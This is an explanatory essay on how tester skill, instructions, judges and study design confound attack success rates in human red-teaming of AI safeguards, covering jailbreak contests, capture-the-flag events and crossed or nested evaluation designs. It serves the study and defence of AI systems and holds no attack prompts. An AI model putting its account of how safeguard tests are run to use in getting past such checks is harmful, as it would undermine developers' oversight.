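# Separating tester skill from model weakness in human-driven safety evaluations

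## Why the person doing the testing changes the result

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s for staff who modelled Soviet behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security later adopted it. In AI, a red team tries to make a model do something its developer wants to prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions or leaking private data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists red teaming as a common way to judge risk. It also warns that who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds of attacks they run can significantly influence the outcome.

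In a human-driven safety evaluation, a person (the tester) tries to make a model or system (the target model) behave unsafely, and a judge decides whether the tester succeeded. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) distinguish manual testing, where people write the prompts, from automated testing, where a model or a template generates them, and note that the two can be combined.

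*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports on a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. In one scenario, testers tried to get a chatbot to reveal the plot of a television series to someone who had asked for no spoilers. The plot stood in for private or dangerous information. The glossary that NIST (2025) published with the results defines a session as one tester paired with one application. After each scenario, the red teamers wrote down how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Separate annotators read the pilot's 508 dialogues and recorded, among other things, whether the application had broken its rules. The tester and the annotators could therefore each give a verdict on the same session.

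The usual summary of such an exercise is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by the total. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people made 82 attempts to draw harmful output from language models, mostly in 45-minute sessions. Each attempt was a whole conversation of 1 to 26 turns. The researchers counted 52 successes, 16 failures and 14 ambiguous cases, which gives a success rate of 63% (52 of 82). The rate is 80% if the ambiguous cases count as successes and 76% if they are excluded.

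A developer who only wants examples of failures to fix has little need to know who found them, but who did the testing matters when results are compared. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that evaluators now routinely use attack success rates to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another or that a new safeguard worked. They argue that the rates often cannot support such claims. When people do the testing, one reason is that the systems being compared may have had different testers.

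### An invented comparison

Suppose a mix of expert and novice testers makes 100 attempts against each of two models, A and B. The numbers here are made up.

| Testers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Novices | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Everyone | 34 of 100 (34%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |
| Reweighted to equal shares | 25% | 32.5% |

Experts and novices both succeed less often against A than against B. Yet the overall success rate is 12 percentage points higher against A, so A looks like the weaker model to anyone who sees only the totals.

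The reversal comes from the way a total is built. The overall rate is an average of the two groups' rates, in which each group counts in proportion to its share of the attempts:

- Model A: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%
- Model B: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 15% = 22%

A's total consists mostly of expert attempts and B's mostly of novice attempts. Tester skill is therefore a confound, meaning that it differs between the compared groups and also affects the outcome, so a careless reader can mistake its effect for a difference between the models.

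Statisticians call the full reversal Simpson's paradox. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, attribute it to an overlooked confounding variable that is disproportionately allocated, and the invented table has both features. The best-known case is graduate admissions at Berkeley. In the stylised version in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, one faculty admits 97% of women and 91% of men, and the other admits 33% of women and 20% of men. Overall, though, 84% of men and only 78% of women are admitted, because a larger share of the women applied to the faculty that rejects most applicants.

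The table's last row corrects for this by recalculating both models' rates as if they had faced the same mix of testers. With equal shares of experts and novices, A's rate is the average of 40% and 10%, which is 25%, and B's is the average of 50% and 15%, which is 32.5%. Epidemiologists call this standardisation and use it to compare populations with different age structures. *Indirect standardization* (Gianicolo, Blettner and Stang, 2026) describes it as one of their oldest techniques. In this example, B comes out weaker whatever the mix, by 5 percentage points if all the testers are novices and by 10 if all are experts. With real data, the choice of mix could also change which model comes out weaker.

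More attempts in the same proportions would not have corrected the ranking. With 100 attempts on each model, the 12-point gap in the totals has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way, treating the attempts as independent. With 1,000 on each, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, which would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong ranking. To correct it, they need a record of who made each attempt and some attempts by both groups on both models. If experts had attacked only A and novices only B, the evaluators could not have reweighted the results to compare the models under the same mix of testers.

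### How much real testers differ

A ten-day public contest run by two security companies, Hack The Box and HackerOne, in September 2025 offers evidence on whether a fourfold gap between experts and novices is realistic. It was a capture-the-flag event, in which players collect a hidden piece of text for each task they solve, and all 11 tasks involved getting past the defences of an AI application. Everyone faced the same tasks, so the differences in results come mainly from the players' skill, the time they put in and, because language models respond unpredictably, some luck.

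Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed the logs in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. Of 504 registrants, 217 were active, meaning that they solved at least one task, and 72 of those solved all 11. The median active player solved 10 tasks, and the total number of solves suggests that the 93 who solved fewer than 10 averaged about five each. These results are less stark than the paper's contrast between the third who solved everything and the many who "solved very little", which Hack The Box's own summary, *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* by b3rt0ll0 z4nn (2025), repeats. "Very little" fits the 287 registrants who solved nothing, but some of them may never have attempted a task.

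The clearest evidence of skill is in the final task, a scenario with several layers of defence. Of the 124 players who solved at least 10 tasks, 73 (59%) solved the final one, compared with one of the other 93. Part of that gap is effort, because all 124 of the stronger players opened the task and 47 of the other 93 never did. But of the 46 weaker players who did open it, only one solved it. The final task itself counts towards the ten, but leaving it out hardly changes the result. Of the 123 players who had solved every other task, 72 also solved the final one, compared with 2 of the remaining 94.

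The same people performed almost alike on the opening task, which 213 of the 217 solved. Replacing the testers would therefore have little effect on the score of an evaluation made up of easy tasks, but a greater effect if the tasks were hard.

Recruitment adds to the spread in results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack one of its safeguards, mostly through a public call for applicants. A language model graded the applications from 1 to 5 on effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but screened and unscreened groups differ before testing begins, so a difference in their success rates may have nothing to do with the models.

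### Log-odds and the tester effect

Percentages are an awkward scale for describing a tester's skill because differences look small near 0%. In the invented table, experts do 10 points better against B than against A, while novices do only 5 points better. This is mostly because a novice who succeeds 10% of the time is already near the bottom of the scale, so the gap doesn't show that B's extra weakness matters twice as much to experts.

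The standard workaround uses the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1, and a rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the chance of success. It is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above, and has no minimum or maximum. The experts in the table have log-odds of −0.41 on A and 0 on B, and the novices have −2.20 and −1.73. On this scale, moving from A to B adds nearly the same amount for both groups, 0.41 for experts and 0.46 for novices. The gap between experts and novices is also nearly constant, at 1.79 on A and 1.73 on B.

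That near-constancy lets us describe a tester's skill without naming the model. A tester effect is how much more or less often a tester succeeds than the average tester on the same model and task. On the log-odds scale, with experts and novices in equal numbers, it is about +0.9 for each expert in the table and −0.9 for each novice. An expert's odds of success are therefore roughly two and a half times the average tester's against either model.

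Among players who tried the contest's final task, the stronger and weaker groups differed by about 4.2 in log-odds, more than twice the gap of 1.8 in the invented table. The figure is rough because it depends on a single success in the weaker group, and it measures whether a player ever solved the task in ten days rather than whether one attempt succeeded. Still, it suggests that the table's gap is not exaggerated.

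### What else travels with the tester

Skill is the most obvious difference between testers, but other differences, such as effort, can also distort a comparison. For example, 47 players never opened the final task. An evaluator who counts untried tasks as failures will mistake low effort for low skill or model strength.

Testers also choose what to attack. In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that crowds of testers with limited time, including those in Anthropic's 2022 study, tended to concentrate on kinds of harm where they could succeed easily, so harder ones could go untested. When testers can also choose the model, as in the Gray Swan competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), their choices partly determine the mix of skill applied to each model.

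Some of the effect that seems to come from the tester comes from the organiser's instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods and found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then kept one automated attacker fixed and varied only its instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they did not. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31). Because the attacker was a program, it is still unclear how strongly people respond to such changes. The evidence on examples is also weaker than it looks, because the instructions that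 contained them differed from the rest in other ways too.

Finally, the attack success rate can change with the judge, even when the tester and model stay the same. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 520 responses from one model to several automated judges. One judge put the attack success rate at 1.9% and another at 7.7%. When they added a second model, the first judge rated it more vulnerable than the original model, and the other rated it less vulnerable.

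## Deciding what the score should mean

An evaluator could correctly report that 34% of the active players in the Hack The Box contest solved its final task, or 15% of everyone who registered, or 2% of the weaker players who opened that task. An AI model's weakness likewise depends on who is attacking it, what they are trying to get and how long they keep trying.

Computer security ratings take these conditions into account. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, rates an attack by what the attacker needs. In the general version of the scheme, as GlobalPlatform (2026) summarises it, an attack gets up to 19 points for the time it takes, up to 11 for inside knowledge of the product, up to 10 for limited access to it and up to 8 for expertise. The expertise score ranges from 0 for an attack a layman can carry out to 8 for one that needs a team of several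 experts. A product that only high-scoring attacks can break is stronger than one that a layman can break in a week.

Guidance on AI has begun to require similar statements. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute advises developers to state their assumptions and the threat actors they have in mind. The EU's code of practice for AI requires signatories to run evaluations that match the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

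### Success rates as estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues offer the most complete account of what an evaluator has to specify. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a target quantity, which statisticians call an estimand: the precise number that the evaluator wants to know. Defining it takes three ingredients:

- success criteria, meaning exactly which responses count as unsafe
- a distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests attackers make and how often they make each one
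- the conditions of attack, such as what the attackers know, what access they have and what limits they work under.

The evaluator also needs a rule for combining individual results into one rate. If each goal gets a single try, the target quantity is the probability that the response meets the success criteria for a goal drawn from the distribution. If each goal gets K tries and one success is enough, it is the probability that at least one of the K responses meets the criteria. Researchers call estimates of both "attack success rates", although the second can be far higher for the same model and the same attack.

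The framework's worked examples are mostly automated attacks. When people attack the model, the conditions must also include the population the testers come from, such as security professionals or members of the public. The target quantity is then an average over testers as well as goals, so it changes with the population even if the model stays the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain when two rates are comparable using a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. A researcher who calls the new treatment superior is also claiming that the result extends to patients outside the trial, and that three-year survival is a good enough measure of superiority, whatever the side effects and costs. If the researcher had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard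 care, readers would reject the comparison however many patients took part, because a bigger trial would only measure the two mismatched quantities more precisely.

Two success rates are therefore comparable if their target quantities are worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate accurately measures its own target quantity, which the paper calls measurement validity. An earlier workshop version, *Red Teaming*, held that the rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems.

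One of the paper's examples of a flawed comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, and an established rival, GCG, succeeded on 31%. But for each request, they generated 392 responses with their own method, picked the most promising one and scored that one, while GCG got only one response. With 392 independent tries, even a method that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but the gap between 89% and 31% is not evidence that it is.

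Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how much repetition alone can achieve. In an earlier study, 31% of harmful requests succeeded against the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat when researchers sent each one once, unaltered. The best of that study's 17 specialised attack methods reached 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same requests 50 times, with the model set to give more varied responses, and 83% succeeded at least once. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the best method's apparent advantage could have come from extra tries.

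Such differences can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attack methods on 50 requests to one model, and one method led by 32 percentage points. After they changed how many responses each method could generate and how one of them organised its search, the same method trailed by 50 points. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

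Measurement validity can fail even when the target quantities match. The earlier study of 17 attack methods included ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, and it reported a success rate above 80% for them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that answering one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on these requests is therefore little evidence about a model's safety. Errors by the judge can also undermine validity, particularly if they are more common on one model than on the other.

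### Four quantities, two rankings

Human testing can measure at least four quantities: the success rate of the average tester from a stated population, of a named expert team, or of the best of k testers, and whether anyone succeeds at all. An invented example shows how much these can differ. One in ten testers always succeeds against model A, and the rest never do. Against model B, every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, whoever makes it. The evaluators draw ten testers at random from a large population and give each of them 20 attempts on each model.

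| Target quantity | Model A | Model B | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tester's success rate | 10% | 5% | A |
| Success rate of a three-person expert team, one of whom can break A | 33% | 5% | A |
| Success rate of a three-person expert team, none of whom can break A | 0% | 5% | B |
| Expected success rate of the best of ten testers | 65% | 5% | A |
| Chance that at least one of ten testers succeeds | 65% | over 99.9% | B |

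The 65% for model A is the chance that a group of ten testers includes somebody who can break it, which is 1 − 0.9¹⁰. For model B, the ten testers make 200 attempts in total, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or nearly 1.

The average is the usual choice, and it is the right one for predicting how many harmful responses a model will give to a known group of users. But it can mislead a developer who worries about how many people get access to something dangerous. If 1,000 people from this population each make 20 attempts, A will produce about 2,000 harmful responses and B about 1,000. All of A's will go to about 100 people, while about 640 people will get at least one from B, so this developer should worry more about B.

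A named team's score describes only that team, unless there is evidence that other experts are like its members. In the example, changing one team member moves A's score from 0% to 33%. The tester who always breaks A has no advantage on B, a pattern called a tester-model interaction, so a strong record on one model would be a poor guide to hiring testers for the other.

The best-of-k score depends on how many testers are recruited. Against A, the expected success rate of the best tester is 10% with one tester, 41% with five, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty, so a company that hires more testers will tend to get a worse score for the same model. Against B, adding testers does not change the best tester's true rate, because everyone is equally good.

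An evaluator also can't work out such figures from the average alone. If every tester had a 10% chance against A on each attempt, ten testers with 20 attempts each would be almost certain to succeed at least once. The true figure is 65%, because all of the successes come from a few people. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) addresses a similar problem for harmful requests that differ in difficulty. Its method fits a distribution of success chances to a small number of attempts on each request, then uses that distribution to predict the success rate after many more.

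When one failure is unacceptable, the natural thing to measure is whether any tester succeeds. Anthropic's red teaming in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*, is close to this. Participants look for a single strategy that draws detailed answers to all eight harmful requests in a set, and an answer counts if it scores at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. If even one participant finds such a strategy, that proves the safeguard can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of "existence proof" from their criticism because it doesn't compare rates.

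It is a fragile way to rank models, though. If each of the ten testers makes one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% against A and 40% against B, so A looks weaker. With three attempts each, the chance against B rises to 79%, which is higher than the chance against A, so B looks weaker. With a hundred testers making 20 attempts each, both chances are above 99.9%, so the measure no longer distinguishes the models.

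### When skill matters for its own sake

Whether a score should adjust for tester skill depends on what the evaluation is meant to find out. A developer who wants to know whether a new safeguard works better than the old one needs the same mix of skill on both sides, because differences between the testers would obscure the answer. A government that wants to know whether amateurs could misuse a model needs a result for amateurs, and adjusting the score to describe an average tester would remove that information.

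*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, illustrates both uses. In July 2026, the team tested attacks on four leading models. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a pool of known techniques, and experts put together another 500 from the same pool. An attack counted as a success if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

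| Attacks | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 1.30 |
| Expert-guided | 385 of 500 (77%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | 1.36 |

Expertise raised the success rate twelvefold on Grok and about 26-fold on Gemini, yet the gap between the two models hardly changed on the log-odds scale. The attacker's skill therefore happened not to distort the comparison of which model is weaker. But skill matters a great deal for the leaderboard's other measure, the cost of finding a successful attack, which Timm and colleagues put at about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Those figures are for random search with FAR.AI's own toolkit. An expert would probably need fewer tries, and a novice without the toolkit might never get started.

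The steady gap offers only limited reassurance about human testing, because the experts built one set of attacks for all the models and did not tailor it to any of them. Testers who can watch a model's responses and adapt have more opportunity to become unusually good at attacking one model, as in the invented example.

Neither kind of attack succeeded against the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues give only a minimum cost for them. They also warn that passing their standard does not guarantee security. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

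### A result for novices

The largest laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices shows how much a result depends on who took part. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured what people could achieve with a model's help rather than whether they could get past its safeguards, but the same problem of skill arises. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The participants spent eight weeks working without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

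Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, even for novices. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut completion by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled all five estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

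Extending the result to people with more training is even harder. An experienced biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may not know that anything is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results differ from reports of AI speeding up trained researchers' work. They found no sign that previous biology experience changed the effect of AI on one task, growing cells. But 84% of the participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so this check mainly compared novices with other novices. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

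Skill plays both roles in this trial. The entry requirement made novices the population of interest, and random assignment made it unlikely that one group of novices would be much more skilled than the other.

"Novice" can also mean different things in different studies. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This is compatible with the laboratory trial's result, because Zhang and colleagues set problems that people could solve at a computer. Their 57 participants were new to biology, but some had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts. Participants in the laboratory trial received a four-hour introduction to using AI.

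Ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants alternated between working with and without AI, so comparing each person's results in the two conditions removed differences in ability between people. But skill still limited the results, as the AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with AI help. This suggests that people better at using the models would have gained more.

### Reporting only the strongest testers

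Some researchers argue that the score should not reflect the average tester. Open competitions attract many beginners, and some entrants submit the same thing repeatedly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that averaging their results may make a defence look stronger than it is. A determined attacker may also work much harder than a paid tester, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving the red team extra advantages.

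The best argument for relying on the strongest testers is that their discoveries can spread. Smartcard certifiers already allow for this. JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* separates the effort of first demonstrating an attack from the effort of repeating it, for example using a script published on the internet. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) raises the same possibility for AI, where people with no harmful intent may find and share a way around a safeguard that novices may then use. In the invented example, if the tester who always breaks A publishes a method that anyone can follow, the success rate against A could rise from 10% to nearly 100%, while nobody has a reliable method against B to publish.

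But a score from the strongest testers is an upper limit on what most attackers can do, and it may be far too high. Clymer and colleagues consider individual attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They want red teamers who are more competent on average than these novices, so that any error is on the safe side. They also record how long each team member takes, instead of keeping only the best result, and they warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf". The Google DeepMind paper acknowledges that researchers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability but don't yet know how to translate this into overall risk.

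The choice should depend on whether other people can reuse a successful attacker's method. If one person's method would work for everyone, the main score should come from the strongest testers, alongside an estimate of how quickly the developer could block the method once it became public. If each attacker has to succeed through their own skill, as the novices in the laboratory did, the success rate for a stated population is more informative. An evaluator who is unsure can report results by skill level, so readers can apply them to the attackers they have in mind.

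Anyone who reports the strongest testers' results should say how many people took part, and should pick those testers using one set of attempts and score them on another. All ten testers have a true success rate of 5% against model B, but after 20 attempts each, the luckiest will have succeeded about 13% of the time on average. On new attempts, that tester's rate would fall to about 5%, while a tester who had always broken model A would keep doing so.

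## Assigning testers to models

Once evaluators know what the score should mean, they have to decide which testers will attack which models. This assignment determines how much of the difference between two models' success rates could come from the testers rather than the models. Evaluators have to choose it before testing starts, because some assignments never produce the data needed for later statistical corrections.

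### Free choice and random assignment

The simplest arrangement is to let testers choose which models to attack, as in the Gray Swan competition. This is easy to organise and works well for finding failures, since people work longest on what interests them. But it doesn't make comparisons between models fair. The best testers may seek out the model with the toughest reputation and so make it look weak. The number of attempts also depends on the results, because someone who fails to break model A may leave after ten attempts, while someone who breaks it at once may stay and repeat the same attack.

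In a nested design, each tester attacks only one model. If the evaluator assigns testers at random, a strong tester is as likely to get model A as model B. Random assignment also balances, on average, traits that nobody measured, such as patience. Testers can spend all their time on one model, as a determined attacker might, and they don't carry over lessons from attacking another. The laboratory trial with biology novices used this design for its two groups.

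Random assignment can still give one model more skilled testers by chance, which matters when testers are few and differ a lot in skill. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from Anthropic, lists the ability of its roughly 300 testers as a possible confound because different people attacked different models. Evaluators can reduce this imbalance by giving all testers a short qualifying test on an unrelated model, pairing those with similar scores, and randomly assigning one member of each pair to each model.

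### Every tester on every model

In a crossed design, each tester attacks every model in the comparison. Agricultural researchers have long used a similar design to compare seeds. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, a summary of work for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, describes researchers dividing fields into plots and planting one type of seed in each plot. A sunny field raises the yield of every seed in it, so comparing seeds within the same field keeps researchers from mistaking extra sun for a better seed. In a safety evaluation, the testers correspond to the fields and the models to the seeds.

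Comparing the models within each tester removes general skill but not the tester-model interaction, which is a tester's unusual effectiveness against one particular model. If a tester's success rate is 20 percentage points above average against both models, the advantage cancels. If it is 20 points above average against A and 10 against B, a 10-point difference remains in that tester's comparison, and only averaging over more testers will reduce its effect.

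To see how much this helps, suppose that attempts succeed 30% of the time on average against each of two models, and that the evaluator can collect at most 400 attempts in total. On each model, the testers' true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, or a variance of 0.0225. General skill accounts for 0.02 of that variance, and tester-model interaction accounts for the other 0.0025.

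Chance adds to this, because even a tester with a fixed success rate will do better on some days than on others. The outcome of a single attempt has a total variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Differences between testers account for 0.0225 of this, and chance accounts for the remaining 0.1875.

The nested design uses 20 testers, 10 on each model, who make 20 attempts each. The crossed design uses 10 testers who make 20 attempts on each model. Either way, each model faces 200 attempts. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimated difference between the models, is:

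- Nested: √[2 × (0.0225/10 + 0.1875/200)] ≈ 0.080
- Crossed: √[2 × (0.0025/10 + 0.1875/200)] ≈ 0.049
- Ignoring testers: √[2 × 0.21/200] ≈ 0.046

In each of the first two formulas, the first term in the inner brackets comes from having only ten testers on a model, and the second comes from having only 200 attempts. The 2 is there because both models' rates contain errors. Crossing testers with models replaces the variance between testers with just the variance of the tester-by-model interaction.

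The 95% margin of error is therefore about 16 points in the nested design and 10 in the crossed one, or slightly more after the usual correction for so few testers. The third formula treats all 400 attempts as independent, so it gives the same answer for both designs. That answer is nearly right for the crossed design but much too small for the nested one. If the two models were equally weak, an evaluator who used the formula on nested data would find a statistically significant difference about 26% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

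With only ten testers on each model, the nested design's standard error would stay above 0.067 no matter how many attempts each tester made. At 20 attempts per tester, it would need about 27 testers per model, or 1,080 attempts in total, to match the crossed design.

The crossed design is also more precise when both designs use the same number of testers. If the nested design's 20 testers each made 10 attempts on each model, their workload would stay the same and the standard error would fall from 0.080 to 0.046. This advantage depends on most skill carrying over from one model to the other. If the whole tester variance of 0.0225 were interaction, the crossed design with ten testers would have the same standard error as the nested one. An evaluator can't use nested data to separate general skill from skill at attacking one model, because each tester has attacked only one.

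### Learning, carry-over and the order of models

The drawback of a crossed design is that testers' performance changes as they work. Practice makes them more effective against later models, and fatigue makes them less effective. They may also learn something from one model that works on the next, which statisticians call carry-over.

If everyone attacks the models in the same order, the evaluator cannot tell these changes from differences between the models. Suppose success rises by 5 points with each session. In the fixed order A, B, C, model C will look 10 points weaker than A even if they are equally strong. A Latin square deals with this by rotating the order, so that each model appears once in each position:

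| Group | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Every model now gets the same average boost of 5 points, so the boost does not affect the comparison. The evaluator should randomly assign testers to groups of about the same size.

Carry-over is harder to remove. Suppose A explains its refusals so fully that testers' success rate rises by 9 percentage points in the session right after they attack it. In the table, B follows A in two of the three groups and C never does, so B's measured success rate is 6 points too high. Using all six possible orders would add 3 points each to B and C, making the comparison between them fair. But A never follows itself, so it would still look 3 points stronger than it should relative to the others. With four models, four orders (ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB) are enough for each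 model to follow every other exactly once, but a model's carry-over still never affects its own score.

Evaluators can reduce carry-over with breaks, with different tasks of similar difficulty for each model, and with practice on an unrelated model beforehand. They can also check for carry-over by analyzing the first sessions alone, before any has occurred, but this loses the benefit of crossing. In the example with ten testers and two models, only five testers would start on each model, and the standard error would be about 0.11, so the check would detect only very large carry-over.

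When carry-over is likely to be strong and one-sided, a nested design with more testers may be better. Carry-over can also be part of what the evaluation is meant to measure, for instance if the attackers of concern would practise on a freely available model before attacking a better-protected one. In that case, the evaluator should give every tester that practice.

### The GSMA challenge

In 2025, the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, ran a public event with a rotated design at its annual congress in Barcelona. The rules in GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* call for three or four sessions of 25 minutes. In each session, 20 to 30 participants attack one model and then rotate to the next, so that every participant attacks every model. Three randomly assigned judges review each submission, and it counts as a success only if two of them approve it. The timetable on MWC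 Barcelona's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* has three sessions, and participants did not know which models they were attacking.

Much of this is good practice for a comparison. Equal sessions limit differences in effort, and random panels make it unlikely that the strictest judges will all see the same model. The organisers planned for 80 to 100 participants, enough for three or four groups to work on different models at once. Rotating the groups through the models in a cycle would produce a Latin square.

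The scoring suits a contest between people better than a comparison of models. Participants choose their own tasks within a category, so the mix of tasks can differ from one model to the next. Their rank depends on how many tasks they complete, which encourages them to reuse in the second session whatever worked in the first. A failed attempt carries no penalty except in a tie, so a participant may submit many careless ones, which would lower a model's attack success rate for reasons that have little to do with the model.

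The event also produced no published comparison of the models. Bariah's *Building Trust in Telecom AI* reports that about 40 people took part, but it describes the results for only one model, TelecomGPT, which Bariah's own university had entered. It gives each category's share of the successful attacks, such as 20.5% for false claims about history and 19.4% for false claims about radio frequencies. Without the number of attempts in each category, these shares can't show which kind of attack worked best or how TelecomGPT compared with the other models.

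DigitalToday's *LGUplus to join MWC AI Red Team Challenge to test AI reliability* reports that the 2026 event would have about 100 participants, 180 minutes of live testing and randomly assigned models. If each participant was assigned only one model, the organisers had moved from a crossed design to a nested one, which is fair on average but less precise for the same number of attempts.

### Hiding which model is which

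Testers who know a model's name may give up early because of its reputation, or try harder because breaking it would be impressive. Those who work for its developer may have a stake in the outcome. Hiding the names removes these influences, and hiding them from the judges as well prevents similar biases in the scoring.

In a test for *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI had forty red teamers attack o1-preview, an early reasoning model, at five settings that controlled how much computing it did before answering. The researchers concealed the setting, randomised the order and rotated the testers between batches of work. Hiding the settings was fairly easy because the testers faced the same model throughout. Different models are harder to disguise, since one may write longer answers or refuse in a recognisable phrase. Evaluators should therefore ask testers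 afterwards to guess which model was which. If the guesses are much better than chance, the models were not properly hidden.

Real attackers usually know which model they are attacking and can look up methods that have worked on it before. A blind test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will fare once such methods have spread. An evaluator who cares about that risk can run a second round with the names revealed.

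### Two answers side by side

Evaluators can match test conditions even more closely by sending each of a tester's messages to two models at once. The tester sees both answers and says which is less safe. This design keeps the tester's skill, effort and choice of topic the same for both models, and neither model is tested first.

OpenAI has used this method in several system cards, its reports on testing new models. For the *o1 System Card* (2024), outside red teamers from its network compared o1 with the older GPT-4o without knowing which was which. They rated o1 safer in 59.75% of the conversations, GPT-4o safer in 28.48%, and the two tied in the rest. Excluding ties, they rated o1 safer about 68% of the time.

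OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* extends the method to three anonymous models. The testers rated their own conversations, and so did their fellow testers and an outside data-labelling company:

| Comparison | Testers themselves | Other testers | Outside company |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini safer than GPT-4o | 73.3% | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| o1 safer than GPT-4o | 71.8% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| o3-mini safer than o1 | 51.9% | 50.4% | 49.9% |

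All three sets of raters found o1 and o3-mini safer than GPT-4o and nearly equal to each other, but the testers, rating their own conversations, saw a smaller advantage over GPT-4o than the other two sets did. Showing both answers to one person controls for differences in attacking skill, but it does not make that person a neutral judge.

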